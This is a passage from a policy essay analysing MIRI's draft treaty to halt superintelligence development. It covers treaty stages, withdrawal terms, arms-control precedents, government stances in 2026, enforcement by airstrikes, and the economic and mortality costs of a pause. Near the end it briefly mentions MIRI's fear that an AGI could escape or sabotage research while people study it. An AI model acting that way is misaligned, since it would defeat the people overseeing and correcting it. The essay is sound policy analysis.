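Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. They sketch one possible route, which they call hypothetical.

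| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; start tracking chips and developing inspection methods |
| 2 | Set up secure lines between senior officials; exchange confidential yearly reports on important AI systems; announce large training runs in advance |
| 3 | Negotiate limits on training and research, and test the inspections on each other |
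| 4 | Put the full agreement into effect and bring in other countries |
| 5 | Use the time to work on alignment and on the social and political problems of superintelligence |
| 6 | Build superintelligence safely |

The first stage has a precedent in a 2024 understanding between the two countries that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The early steps are also useful without the later ones. For example, advance notice of a training run could prevent a panic even if nobody ever banned such runs.

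Arms control is slow. The 1991 START treaty followed nine years of intermittent negotiation, and AI may be able to do frontier research without people in far less time. Seriously alarmed governments would have to skip steps. They might follow the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because inspectors could not reliably detect them. An emergency agreement could likewise begin by halting work at the largest data centres, which each country can already find in the other, and add smaller clusters and research later.

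### Leaving the agreement

A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During those months, it would have to move its larger chip clusters and chip-making machines to council-approved sites abroad or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty with exit terms this strict. After leaving, the country would still face sanctions, and possibly force, if it tried to build superintelligence.

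A government that has decided to leave is the least likely to hand over its chips, and 12 months is long enough for a large training run. With 100,000 H100-equivalents still running, a country could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the estimated size of Claude Mythos 5's, in roughly four months. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards. The two founders could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, new chips could require regular approval from several countries, or members could keep important data centres in third countries. But all three would also let foreigners shut down services that a country had come to rely on, so governments may well refuse these safeguards until they trust each other more and need them less.

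North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built bombs too. The NPT is still a success by ordinary standards, because far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people once feared. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, though, a single country that defied a halt and built it would be enough to kill everyone.

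The NPT also required less of the strongest countries. It let five of them keep their nuclear weapons and asked the others not to acquire any, while the MIRI draft would require the two leaders in AI to stop their own companies. MIRI therefore prefers to compare the agreement with wartime alliances, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler. In China, Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. These cases show that bitter enemies can cooperate when they are frightened enough. But their common enemy had already invaded someone, and none of the allies hoped to own it, as states may hope to own advanced AI. The Chinese truce also didn't prevent Nationalist troops from attacking a Communist army in 1941, during the war with Japan.

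### Cheating and earlier treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of weapons under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned most of their missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. Like the MIRI draft, the treaty had no end date. The United States withdrew in 2019, saying that Russia had violated it, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits either. Inspections had ended in 2001, after only 13 years, and the missile that the United States complained about came later. The ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke, never had inspections.

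Both cases support MIRI's insistence on permanent inspection. The INF Treaty also shows how much a treaty's survival depends on who holds office. An American president can, at least in practice, withdraw from a treaty without the Senate's approval, and a thirty-year halt would have to survive seven or eight presidential elections.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has done much better. Every member of the United Nations has joined. It restricts trade in those chemicals with non-members and has a fund to help poorer countries comply, much like the rewards and penalties MIRI proposes. It has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

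When ozone-depleting chemicals were banned, chemical companies could sell substitutes, and a few illegal factories could only delay the ozone layer's recovery. Under a halt, AI companies could keep selling their existing models as a partial substitute, but nothing would make up for the enormous power and profit that some governments and investors hope to get from superintelligence. Cheating would also have to be detected before it produced a new model.

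### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government had offered to join anything like the MIRI agreement by early December 2026. Donald Trump's statements that autumn were hard to reconcile. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force, which the Washington Examiner covered in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

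The condition about China helps halt advocates most, because a mutual halt would meet it better than any domestic rule. But a president who accepts guardrails may be far from accepting a ban, and Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement they propose would mean giving up America's lead in AI.

The US government has shown that it can act quickly against a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. An alarmed president could therefore take a model off the market without waiting for a new law. However, the order did not stop anyone from training another model. A formal treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of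 the Senate.

China is publicly more open to international rules, but its position is vague. Xi Jinping has said AI must be "secure and controllable", and in July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither statement commits China to any limit on capability. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it might welcome a halt to a race it is losing, or might suspect a plan to keep it behind. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of ControlAI's similar treaty proposal, argues that the proposal misjudges how a one-party system works. The MIRI draft's reliance on whistleblowers is open to the same criticism.

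Britain has made the most ambitious proposal of any of these governments. In September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the prime minister was presenting the country as an honest broker for a global agreement. His calls became more urgent in late November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that the government suspected AI tools had made possible. Britain's AI Security Institute had also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

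*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for a "Manchester Compact". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. AI should also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of these limits training, but if governments applied the first principle strictly, nobody could build a system without good evidence that people could control it. The institute's warning implies that such evidence does not yet exist for much stronger models. Most governments will probably read the principle more loosely.

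Burnham hopes to get the compact through the G20, whose leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027. A year is a long wait at the present pace of AI. Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the timetable could change dramatically, and reports that Britain's AI minister has already advised people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks.

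Voters seem more cautious than their governments. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that position, but in a Gallup poll the same year, 80 percent favoured keeping safety rules even if they slowed AI development. Neither poll covered foreign inspectors or military enforcement, and people often support a policy in a survey without letting it decide their vote.

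### Whether leaders can be persuaded

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development. They expect that to change if leaders come to understand the risk. MIRI adds that the political will to adopt a policy often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support.

Some critics think no amount of understanding would be enough. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation with antra, a contributor to the AI group Anima Labs, who doubts that any country could regulate the training of new AI for more than three or four years without someone defecting. That is more pessimistic than Lifland's estimate of how long a deal might last. The main reason antra gives is that AI is useful in secret. A nuclear weapon does little for a country unless its enemies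 know about it, but a hidden AI could help a government with hacking, planning and research every day. In the two-state example, a cheater would start getting part of the prize long before winning the race.

This is a good objection to treating AI as just another weapon. The draft does reduce the temptation to run a secret programme, because every member could openly use today's models for most purposes, and a secret programme would gain only whatever a better model added. That gain would be small at first and would grow as the programme got closer to superintelligence, but a government that believed in the danger should also be most afraid of its own project at that point.

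antra also doubts that frightened politicians would write good rules. Even with an optimistic 50 percent chance of good regulation after an incident, antra argues, the other 50 percent could permanently damage the prospects for alignment. The author, who went into the conversation in favour of a pause, came out more wary but still thought that a treaty could work if people planned it in advance. That is a sensible use for the MIRI draft even while no government wants to sign it, since officials in a crisis tend to reach for whatever text is ready.

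Yudkowsky and Soares reply that leaders who expected themselves and their children to die would sincerely keep to a treaty and help to enforce it. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that leaders will come to expect those deaths. Burnham heard the warnings from the government's experts, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and asked for oversight and disclosure. The example suggests that leaders who trusted the inspections could favour a mutual halt even if they were much less afraid than Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Most leaders had not publicly shown even that much fear by the end of 2026.

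The halt would not require every leader to be convinced of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if several great powers made clear they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival, even a leader who thought they were wrong would probably not want to test them. Such a leader's compliance would depend on whether they believed the powers would act on this warning.

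## Enforcing the ban against states that refuse

A government that wants superintelligence badly enough may put up with sanctions. Halt advocates say other states must then be willing to stop its project by force, and this part of their plan has drawn the most anger.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

In a March 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky asked governments to track every AI chip sold and to shut down the large clusters, including military ones. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that made large training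 runs less likely.

Within days the article came up at a White House press briefing. Some readers thought Yudkowsky wanted to drop nuclear bombs on data centres. He answered that he had meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk came from how the target might retaliate. In his account, states would use force only as a last resort, to enforce an agreement whose terms they had publicly announced in advance. He opposes violence by individuals and thinks it would not work.

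These clarifications refute the charge that he wanted to use nuclear weapons first, but they do little to reduce the danger of bombing a country that has them.

### What Article XII would allow

Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty would let member states use force, under the name "Protective Actions". A member state may act on credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to, whether or not the developer's country has joined the treaty. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state must first try other means, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips, disable the buildings or bomb the hardware. It must spare civilians and essential services "wherever practical".

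When the attack begins, or as soon as security permits, the attacker must publish its targets, its purpose and its conditions for stopping. It may not use the attack to annex territory, change a government or take resources. The attacker must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, once the chips are verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or once the attacker decides that the threat is over. The other members promise not to retaliate or to treat a measured action as a provocation. The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards and can call for sanctions if it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed.

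The main weakness is that a single member decides whether its own evidence is good enough. Scher and colleagues give an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. They hope members will wait for a ruling but don't require it. The later review is also weak, because the United States or China could block criticism of its own airstrike.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, handles this better. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and decides by majority vote without vetoes. The council also reports each action to all treaty members. A real treaty should go further and require a vote before any attack, except when the delay would let the project finish.

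The website's version is also flawed, because it presumes that any unauthorised development above its training limits aims at superintelligence. If negotiators combined that presumption with the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a training run costing about a million dollars would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, and only the proportionality rule would protect the developer from an airstrike.

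### Why the advocates want the threat in writing

Most arms control agreements don't mention force, and Scher and colleagues admit that theirs doesn't have to either. They include it because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, which works better when everyone knows what will happen. A written rule can also limit the use of force. They want the threat to deter even leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them, since fear of their own project won't restrain those leaders.

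The earlier example of two states shows how much a threat could add. Each state gets 5 if both halt, and a state that wins alone gets 10. A leader who sees no danger in superintelligence would cheat unless detection were certain, because the only penalty for getting caught was a race worth 5. Suppose now that the other side destroys a project it discovers with probability b, which leaves the cheater with 0. If d is the chance of detection, cheating is worth

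10(1 − d) + 5d(1 − b),

which is less than 5 when d > 1 / (1 + b).

A 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter this leader if a strike is sure to follow. The chance has to exceed 67 percent if the leader thinks the other side would strike only half the time, and 91 percent if the leader expects a strike one time in ten. So a credible threat can make up for poor inspections and for a leader nobody can persuade, but a doubtful threat adds little.

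A small state without nuclear weapons would have every reason to believe a joint American and Chinese threat to bomb its data centres, and would probably give in long before an attack. The two founders have much less reason to believe such threats from each other. An American president who ordered the bombing of data centres in Inner Mongolia would risk nuclear retaliation against American cities, and Beijing knows it. Fear of a renewed race probably does more than Article XII to deter either founder from breaking the ban.

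### When a strike would be worth the risk of war

Suppose a strike adds a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills 60 percent of humanity. Climate scientists estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill roughly that share, more than five billion people, mostly through hunger. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3 percent of humanity. Counting only people now alive, the strike is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 3 percentage points.

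If the strike ends the project for good, it cuts the risk of human extinction by the chance that the project would have succeeded multiplied by the chance that its superintelligence would have killed everyone. The table gives this cut in percentage points.

| Chance that the project would succeed | If superintelligence is 95% likely to kill everyone | If 50% likely | If 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
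| 5% | 4.75 (passes) | 2.5 (fails) | 0.5 (fails) |
| 10% | 9.5 (passes) | 5 (passes) | 1 (fails) |
| 50% | 47.5 (passes) | 25 (passes) | 5 (passes) |

By this calculation, a strike on a project with a 10 percent chance of success is justified only if the reader puts the chance of doom above 30 percent. Early critics of the TIME article similarly thought the plan made sense for someone as certain as Yudkowsky but was insane for anyone who put the danger below 20 percent.

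The table overstates the benefit of the strike because it assumes that the project exists and never recovers. Suppose the attackers are 80 percent sure that it exists, and the strike removes only half of the danger because the target rebuilds. For a project with a 10 percent chance of success, the strike then cuts the risk by 0.8 × 0.5 × 9.5 = 3.8 points at 95 percent doom, which is barely enough to justify it. At 10 percent doom, the cut is 0.4 points, and the strike would be worthwhile only if it added less than a 0.7 percent chance of such a war.

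Someone who cares about future generations will set a lower bar, because survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild, whereas extinction is permanent. If extinction is ten times as great a loss as the deaths of everyone now alive, a cut of 0.3 points is enough and even that last case passes. This should worry the argument's supporters as well as its critics, because almost any strike passes if officials value the future highly enough, and they would be filling in these numbers in a crisis, with poor information.

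The test is far easier to pass when the target has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, because the added chance of a catastrophic war may then be a small fraction of one percent. Most of the controversy is about a handful of countries, including those most able to build superintelligence.

### False alarms and pretexts

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode in September. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship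 by force.

Evidence about a data centre would often be harder to check than evidence about a ship's cargo, because satellites cannot see what the chips are computing. A state that wanted someone else to bomb its rival could also plant evidence. Challenge inspections would catch some of these errors if the accused country let the inspectors in. But refusal is weak evidence of guilt. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years, and after the 2003 invasion the Americans found no active programmes to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

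The Iraq war is also a warning that states could use enforcement as a pretext. Article XII forbids this, but the attacking state writes its own statement of purpose. A powerful member that wanted to hit a rival's industry for other reasons would need only some plausible evidence of forbidden training, and any large data centre could arouse suspicion.

### Whether self-defence covers a training run

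The draft bases its right to strike first on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act before an attack that is imminent and that nothing else would stop. But a training run is not an armed attack, and the people carrying it out may want to cure diseases. A court could call it an imminent attack only if it accepted both MIRI's forecast of extinction and a loose reading of "imminent".

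The nearest precedent goes against the draft. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, with the United States voting in favour. A treaty cannot create a wider right of self-defence, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties where they conflict. Members might be able to consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but Article XII is mainly aimed at countries that refuse to join, and they have given no such consent.

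The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace. If the United States and China both wanted a halt, only Russia, Britain or France could veto a resolution to do so. The draft lists an appeal to the council among the steps a member might try first. Including a standing resolution in the agreement from the start would give strikes a much firmer legal basis and show the refusing state that the threat was serious.

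### What earlier strikes achieved

Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 attacks on Iran as precedents for using force. The table also includes Osirak and gives the results.

| Operation | What it destroyed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli airstrike on Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | An unfinished reactor | Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but it greatly expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, which ran until the Gulf War of 1991 |
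| Stuxnet, a computer worm that the US and Israel reportedly made, Iran, about 2010 | Around 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Iran soon replaced them; estimates of the delay run from almost nothing to two years |
| Operation Desert Fox, Iraq, 1998 | Missile factories and other military sites, in four days of American and British bombing | US commanders estimated that Iraq's missile work had lost one to two years; UN inspectors stayed out for four |
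| Israeli and US airstrikes, Iran, June 2025 | Iran's known enrichment plants, or most of what was in them | Inspectors had seen no sign of repairs by October 2026, but had lost track of the uranium |

The strikes on Iran are the most recent and most instructive case. They began on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined nine days later. In late October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged sites, according to PTI's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). That is at least 16 months of delay at the known plants, though the attackers had bombed Iran again in the meantime.

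Grossi was still worried about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In June 2026 the IAEA had no information about the state of Iran's stockpile and said it could not carry out its duties (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). By November Iran had still not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in June 2025, and the agency was "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran had declared this plant in 2025 but had never let anyone inspect it. The agency did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

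Desert Fox had a similar result. In both countries the attackers destroyed buildings but lost the inspectors, whom a halt needs more than almost anything else. The problem would be worse with AI, because a model's weights fit on a few drives and are much easier to hide than half a tonne of uranium, and staff would remember the methods.

Israel's destruction of a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007 is a better precedent for the advocates, because Syria is not known to have replaced it. Syria was weak, had no other site like it, and had depended on foreign help to build it. A poor country with ten thousand smuggled chips in one building would be in much the same position.

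### How long bombing would delay an AI project

Little was known before 2026 about how data centres fare in a war. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Water from fire suppression systems caused further damage. According to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*, Iranian state media said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. In September, Amazon gave up trying to recover data stored only at two of the damaged facilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that most customers had already resumed work elsewhere from backups or other copies.

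Russia and Ukraine then attacked each other's data centres. Russian attacks disrupted internet access for 100,000 households in Ukraine, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). In October Ukraine retaliated with drone strikes on three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and Russians had trouble paying for things, sending email and finding their way around. The sites held Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* describes two strikes in two days that knocked parts of a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga offline. That is enough power to run roughly 45,000 H100s.

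These attacks show that drones can disable a very large data centre and that ordinary people lose services as a result, though none of the attackers was trying to prevent superintelligence. Ukraine also hit data centres in Russia, a nuclear power, without provoking a nuclear response. That is mildly reassuring, but the two countries had been at war for years and Russia is not close to the frontier of AI. A government that believed it was about to gain lasting supremacy from its data centres might react very differently.

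*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates how long such attacks would delay the two leading countries. It models each country's chips and how those chips help improve its methods, then removes some of the chips. In the model, even extensive attacks delay superintelligence by only about one to five years, and attacks in the last year before superintelligence delay it by at most three. Such attacks would mean hitting several dozen targets in a nuclear-armed country.

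The delay is short because new chips keep arriving. Suppose a country's stock of chips would triple in a year, from 1 unit to 3. If an attacker destroys 90 percent of the stock at the start, the country still adds 2 units and ends the year with 2.1, which puts it only about four months behind. Bombing the chip factories causes a much longer delay if it happens early, before the country has most of the chips it needs, but leaders are least likely to order an attack then because there is little evidence of danger. The target can also seize the surviving chips from other companies and give them to its best AI developer. In the model, this nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories.

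These results count against trying to hold back the United States or China by bombing alone. They are less relevant to a small country that defies a coalition of both. In the model, the target keeps building data centres as planned, but the coalition would already have cut off the small country's supply of chips. A country that lost 90 percent of its chips and could buy no more would have to wait for better methods to make up the loss. That would take about two years if the computation needed for a given result falls to a third each year, or one year if it falls to a tenth. The coalition would therefore have to keep watching the country, and perhaps strike again, unless the ban on research also held.

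### Deterrence without a treaty

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed that states could restrain each other by sabotage without agreeing to a halt. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They reason that a state which builds superintelligence alone could dominate the others, so its rivals will not let it finish. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the forecast that great powers would use cyberattacks on foreign data centres, or even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure used for training. Knowing this, each state would hold back or negotiate.

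Both plans rely on data centres being expensive, exposed and slow to replace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to stop any one country from getting far ahead, but AI development could continue at a pace that rivals tolerated. MIRI wants to stop everyone, including two rivals who would be happy to build superintelligence together.

Most critics of sabotage as a deterrent doubt that states would carry out the threat. An attack could bring massive retaliation, no obvious event would mark the time to act, and leaders who think they are about to win may accept great risks. A commenter on Hendrycks's post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* liked its candour about physical attacks but felt that it presented its authors' preferred outcomes as inevitable, and that this might help bring them about.

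A treaty deals with some of these objections. Its training limit makes clear what is forbidden, inspectors supply shared evidence, and the other members have promised not to side with the target. But a nuclear-armed target could still do just as much damage in return. And a country that accepts the limit will rarely need to be bombed, so Article XII would mostly be used against countries that had rejected it.

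Even so, states could still use force if the agreement left it out. The Washington think tank CNAS recommended in *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China got there first. CNAS assumes continuing rivalry and no halt. Governments that think this way could attack each other's data centres with no agreed limits, no duty to try sanctions first and nobody to review the evidence. Compared with that, even a badly drafted Article XII might prevent some wars, provided it did not make leaders quicker to start one.

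## Weighing the costs of a halt

A halt would have serious downsides even if it never led to a war. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, cost the industry and financial markets money, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian rule. They think racing to superintelligence would be worse. Whether they are right depends on how large each downside is and whose losses we count.

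### Medicine and science

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent all those deaths from its first day, a 13-year halt would result in about 800 million deaths that it could have prevented. That equals the expected deaths from a 10 percent risk of extinction. If superintelligence could prevent only half the deaths, a halt would take 26 years to reach the same number.

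The real loss would build up more slowly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that trials may limit medical progress more than drug discovery does, and want to find ways to speed up testing. Governments could work on that during a halt.

Under the MIRI draft, people would keep today's models, and researchers could keep building specialised medical systems. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its makers a share of a Nobel Prize and took an estimated 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. Under the draft, anyone could train an equivalent system without permission. The loss would therefore be whatever better general models would add.

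Progress in 2026 gives some idea of how much that could be. OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success rate between March and October on research tasks that take a person a few hours. A halt now would prevent the next such gain. But Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. In their tests, expert reviewers flatly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. Scientists could therefore keep using existing models for a lot of well-defined work during a halt, but AI that can run a whole research programme would be postponed. Such an AI would probably bring much of the medical benefit, but also much of the danger, because it could design its successors.

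### Investment and debt

Many buyers in Anthropic's $81 billion public offering were surely counting on models that do not exist yet, so a halt would make their shares worth much less. The world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would cost about $600 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. Many could keep running existing models during a halt, but companies would have little reason to order more.

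Debt could spread the damage from a halt to people who own no AI shares. In the autumn of 2025, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and Oracle $18 billion, while both were spending heavily on data centres. When technology shares collapsed after 2000, American investors lost about $5 trillion, but the recession was mild. The crash of 2008 did far more harm because banks and households had borrowed so much against houses. The more AI companies borrow, the more a halt would resemble 2008. This is a reason to halt early or not at all.

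Even a huge financial loss is small compared with a modest risk of extinction. Suppose a halt cost $10 trillion. At $1 million per life, far less than American regulators use, eight billion lives are worth $8,000 trillion, so the halt would be worth it if it cut the risk by more than about 0.13 percentage points. Lost growth could make the cost much larger. If better AI would have added one percentage point to world growth every year for twenty years, a halt would cost about $260 trillion at today's level of output, and it would have to cut the risk by just over 3 points. Someone who puts the danger at 10 percent could still favor a halt on those terms, but someone who puts it at 1 percent could not, because even eliminating the risk would cut it by only 1 point.

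### Surveillance and state power

To enforce a halt, governments would place inspectors in data centres, keep track of researchers and perhaps screen what people ask AI models. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (September 2023), Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, opposed even a successful global pause, arguing that the global institutions needed for such enforcement would make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely. In the discussion that followed, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if the pause succeeded, and the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 percent.

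Advocates of a halt reply that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without having created a world dictatorship. The comparison supports their case, although AI is used in far more workplaces than nuclear material is. Scher and colleagues also think their agreement carries less authoritarian risk than the present course, which might leave one company or government in sole control of a superintelligence.

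Belrose's estimate looks too high for a treaty between two rivals that inspect each other, since neither would hand its army or police to a world government. The greater danger is that each would use the treaty as an excuse to watch its own citizens. That danger would grow as AI methods improved, because inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. Negotiators could reduce it by making the powers to monitor researchers lapse unless legislatures renewed them, though that would restrain the United States more than China.

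### Chips and ideas that accumulate

A ban on training could make the eventual danger worse if computing power and training methods kept advancing. Suppose that each year the computing power available for a single training run doubles, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. After a ten-year ban, developers could train a model with about 60 million times as much effective computation (2¹⁰ × 3¹⁰). People would go from today's models to vastly stronger ones without any experience of the models in between. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that such jumps are especially dangerous because they leave little chance to learn from mistakes.

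This is a strong objection to a pause that covers only training. The MIRI draft answers most of it by letting the coalition cap chip production and by restricting research. If factories only replaced old chips, the jump after ten years would be about threefold if methods improved at a tenth of their former pace, and closer to fortyfold if they improved at a third of it. The worst case is an agreement that allows chips to pile up in supervised data centres and then collapses, because each government could seize the chips on its territory and start training immediately.

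### Bostrom's sum for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to take the danger seriously, has since made the best-known case against waiting too long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, in this case ordinary mortality. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and says that this is one perspective among several and does not by itself support any policy.

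Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If an aligned superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Launching it now then gives people more years on average than never launching it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

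The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 percent. The calculation also compares launching today with never launching, but MIRI wants to build superintelligence eventually.

Many people value distant years less than near ones. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 32.6 years of life today and 40 expected years are worth 18.2, so the limit falls from 97 percent to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44 percent. Risk aversion has a smaller effect. With the degree that Bostrom takes from health economics, and no discounting, the limit falls to about 93 percent.

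### The value of waiting

Waiting changes the answer much more, provided the risk falls in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. One more year of waiting cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points. But in Bostrom's model, 2.5 percent of people die each year, and each of them loses an 80 percent chance of a very long life, which also comes to 2 points. The best time to launch is therefore close. More exactly, it comes when the risk has fallen to

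(d − e) / (d + g),

where d is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), e is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and g is the rate at which the risk declines (0.105 for a tenth a year). That gives 18.6 percent. The table shows how long Bostrom's model would have people wait, first without discounting and then with a discount of 3 percent a year.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 95% |
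|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait / no wait | No wait / never launch | No wait / never launch |
| 1% | No wait / no wait | No wait / 29 years | 31 years / 93 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11 years | 15.5 years / 17 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.8 years / 4.9 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk falling by 1 percent a year. A reader of the online version recalculated the waits and found that this one should be 31.4 years, and the formula above gives the same result.

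A bigger problem is the model's constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. It does give an average of 40 more years of life, but 62 million deaths a year among about 8.2 billion people is only 0.75 percent. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die several decades from now, so far fewer of them would die in the first years of a wait than the model assumes. If the rate rises to about 0.9 percent over the next ten years as they age, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to around 7 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, that means waiting about ten years instead of eight months. Old and sick people would still have reason to prefer an earlier launch, as Bostrom points out.

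Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have an AGI to study. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. But in his model, all the danger comes at launch. MIRI fears that an AGI could escape or sabotage the research while people were still studying it. If so, building one sooner would also bring the danger sooner.

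### Counting future generations

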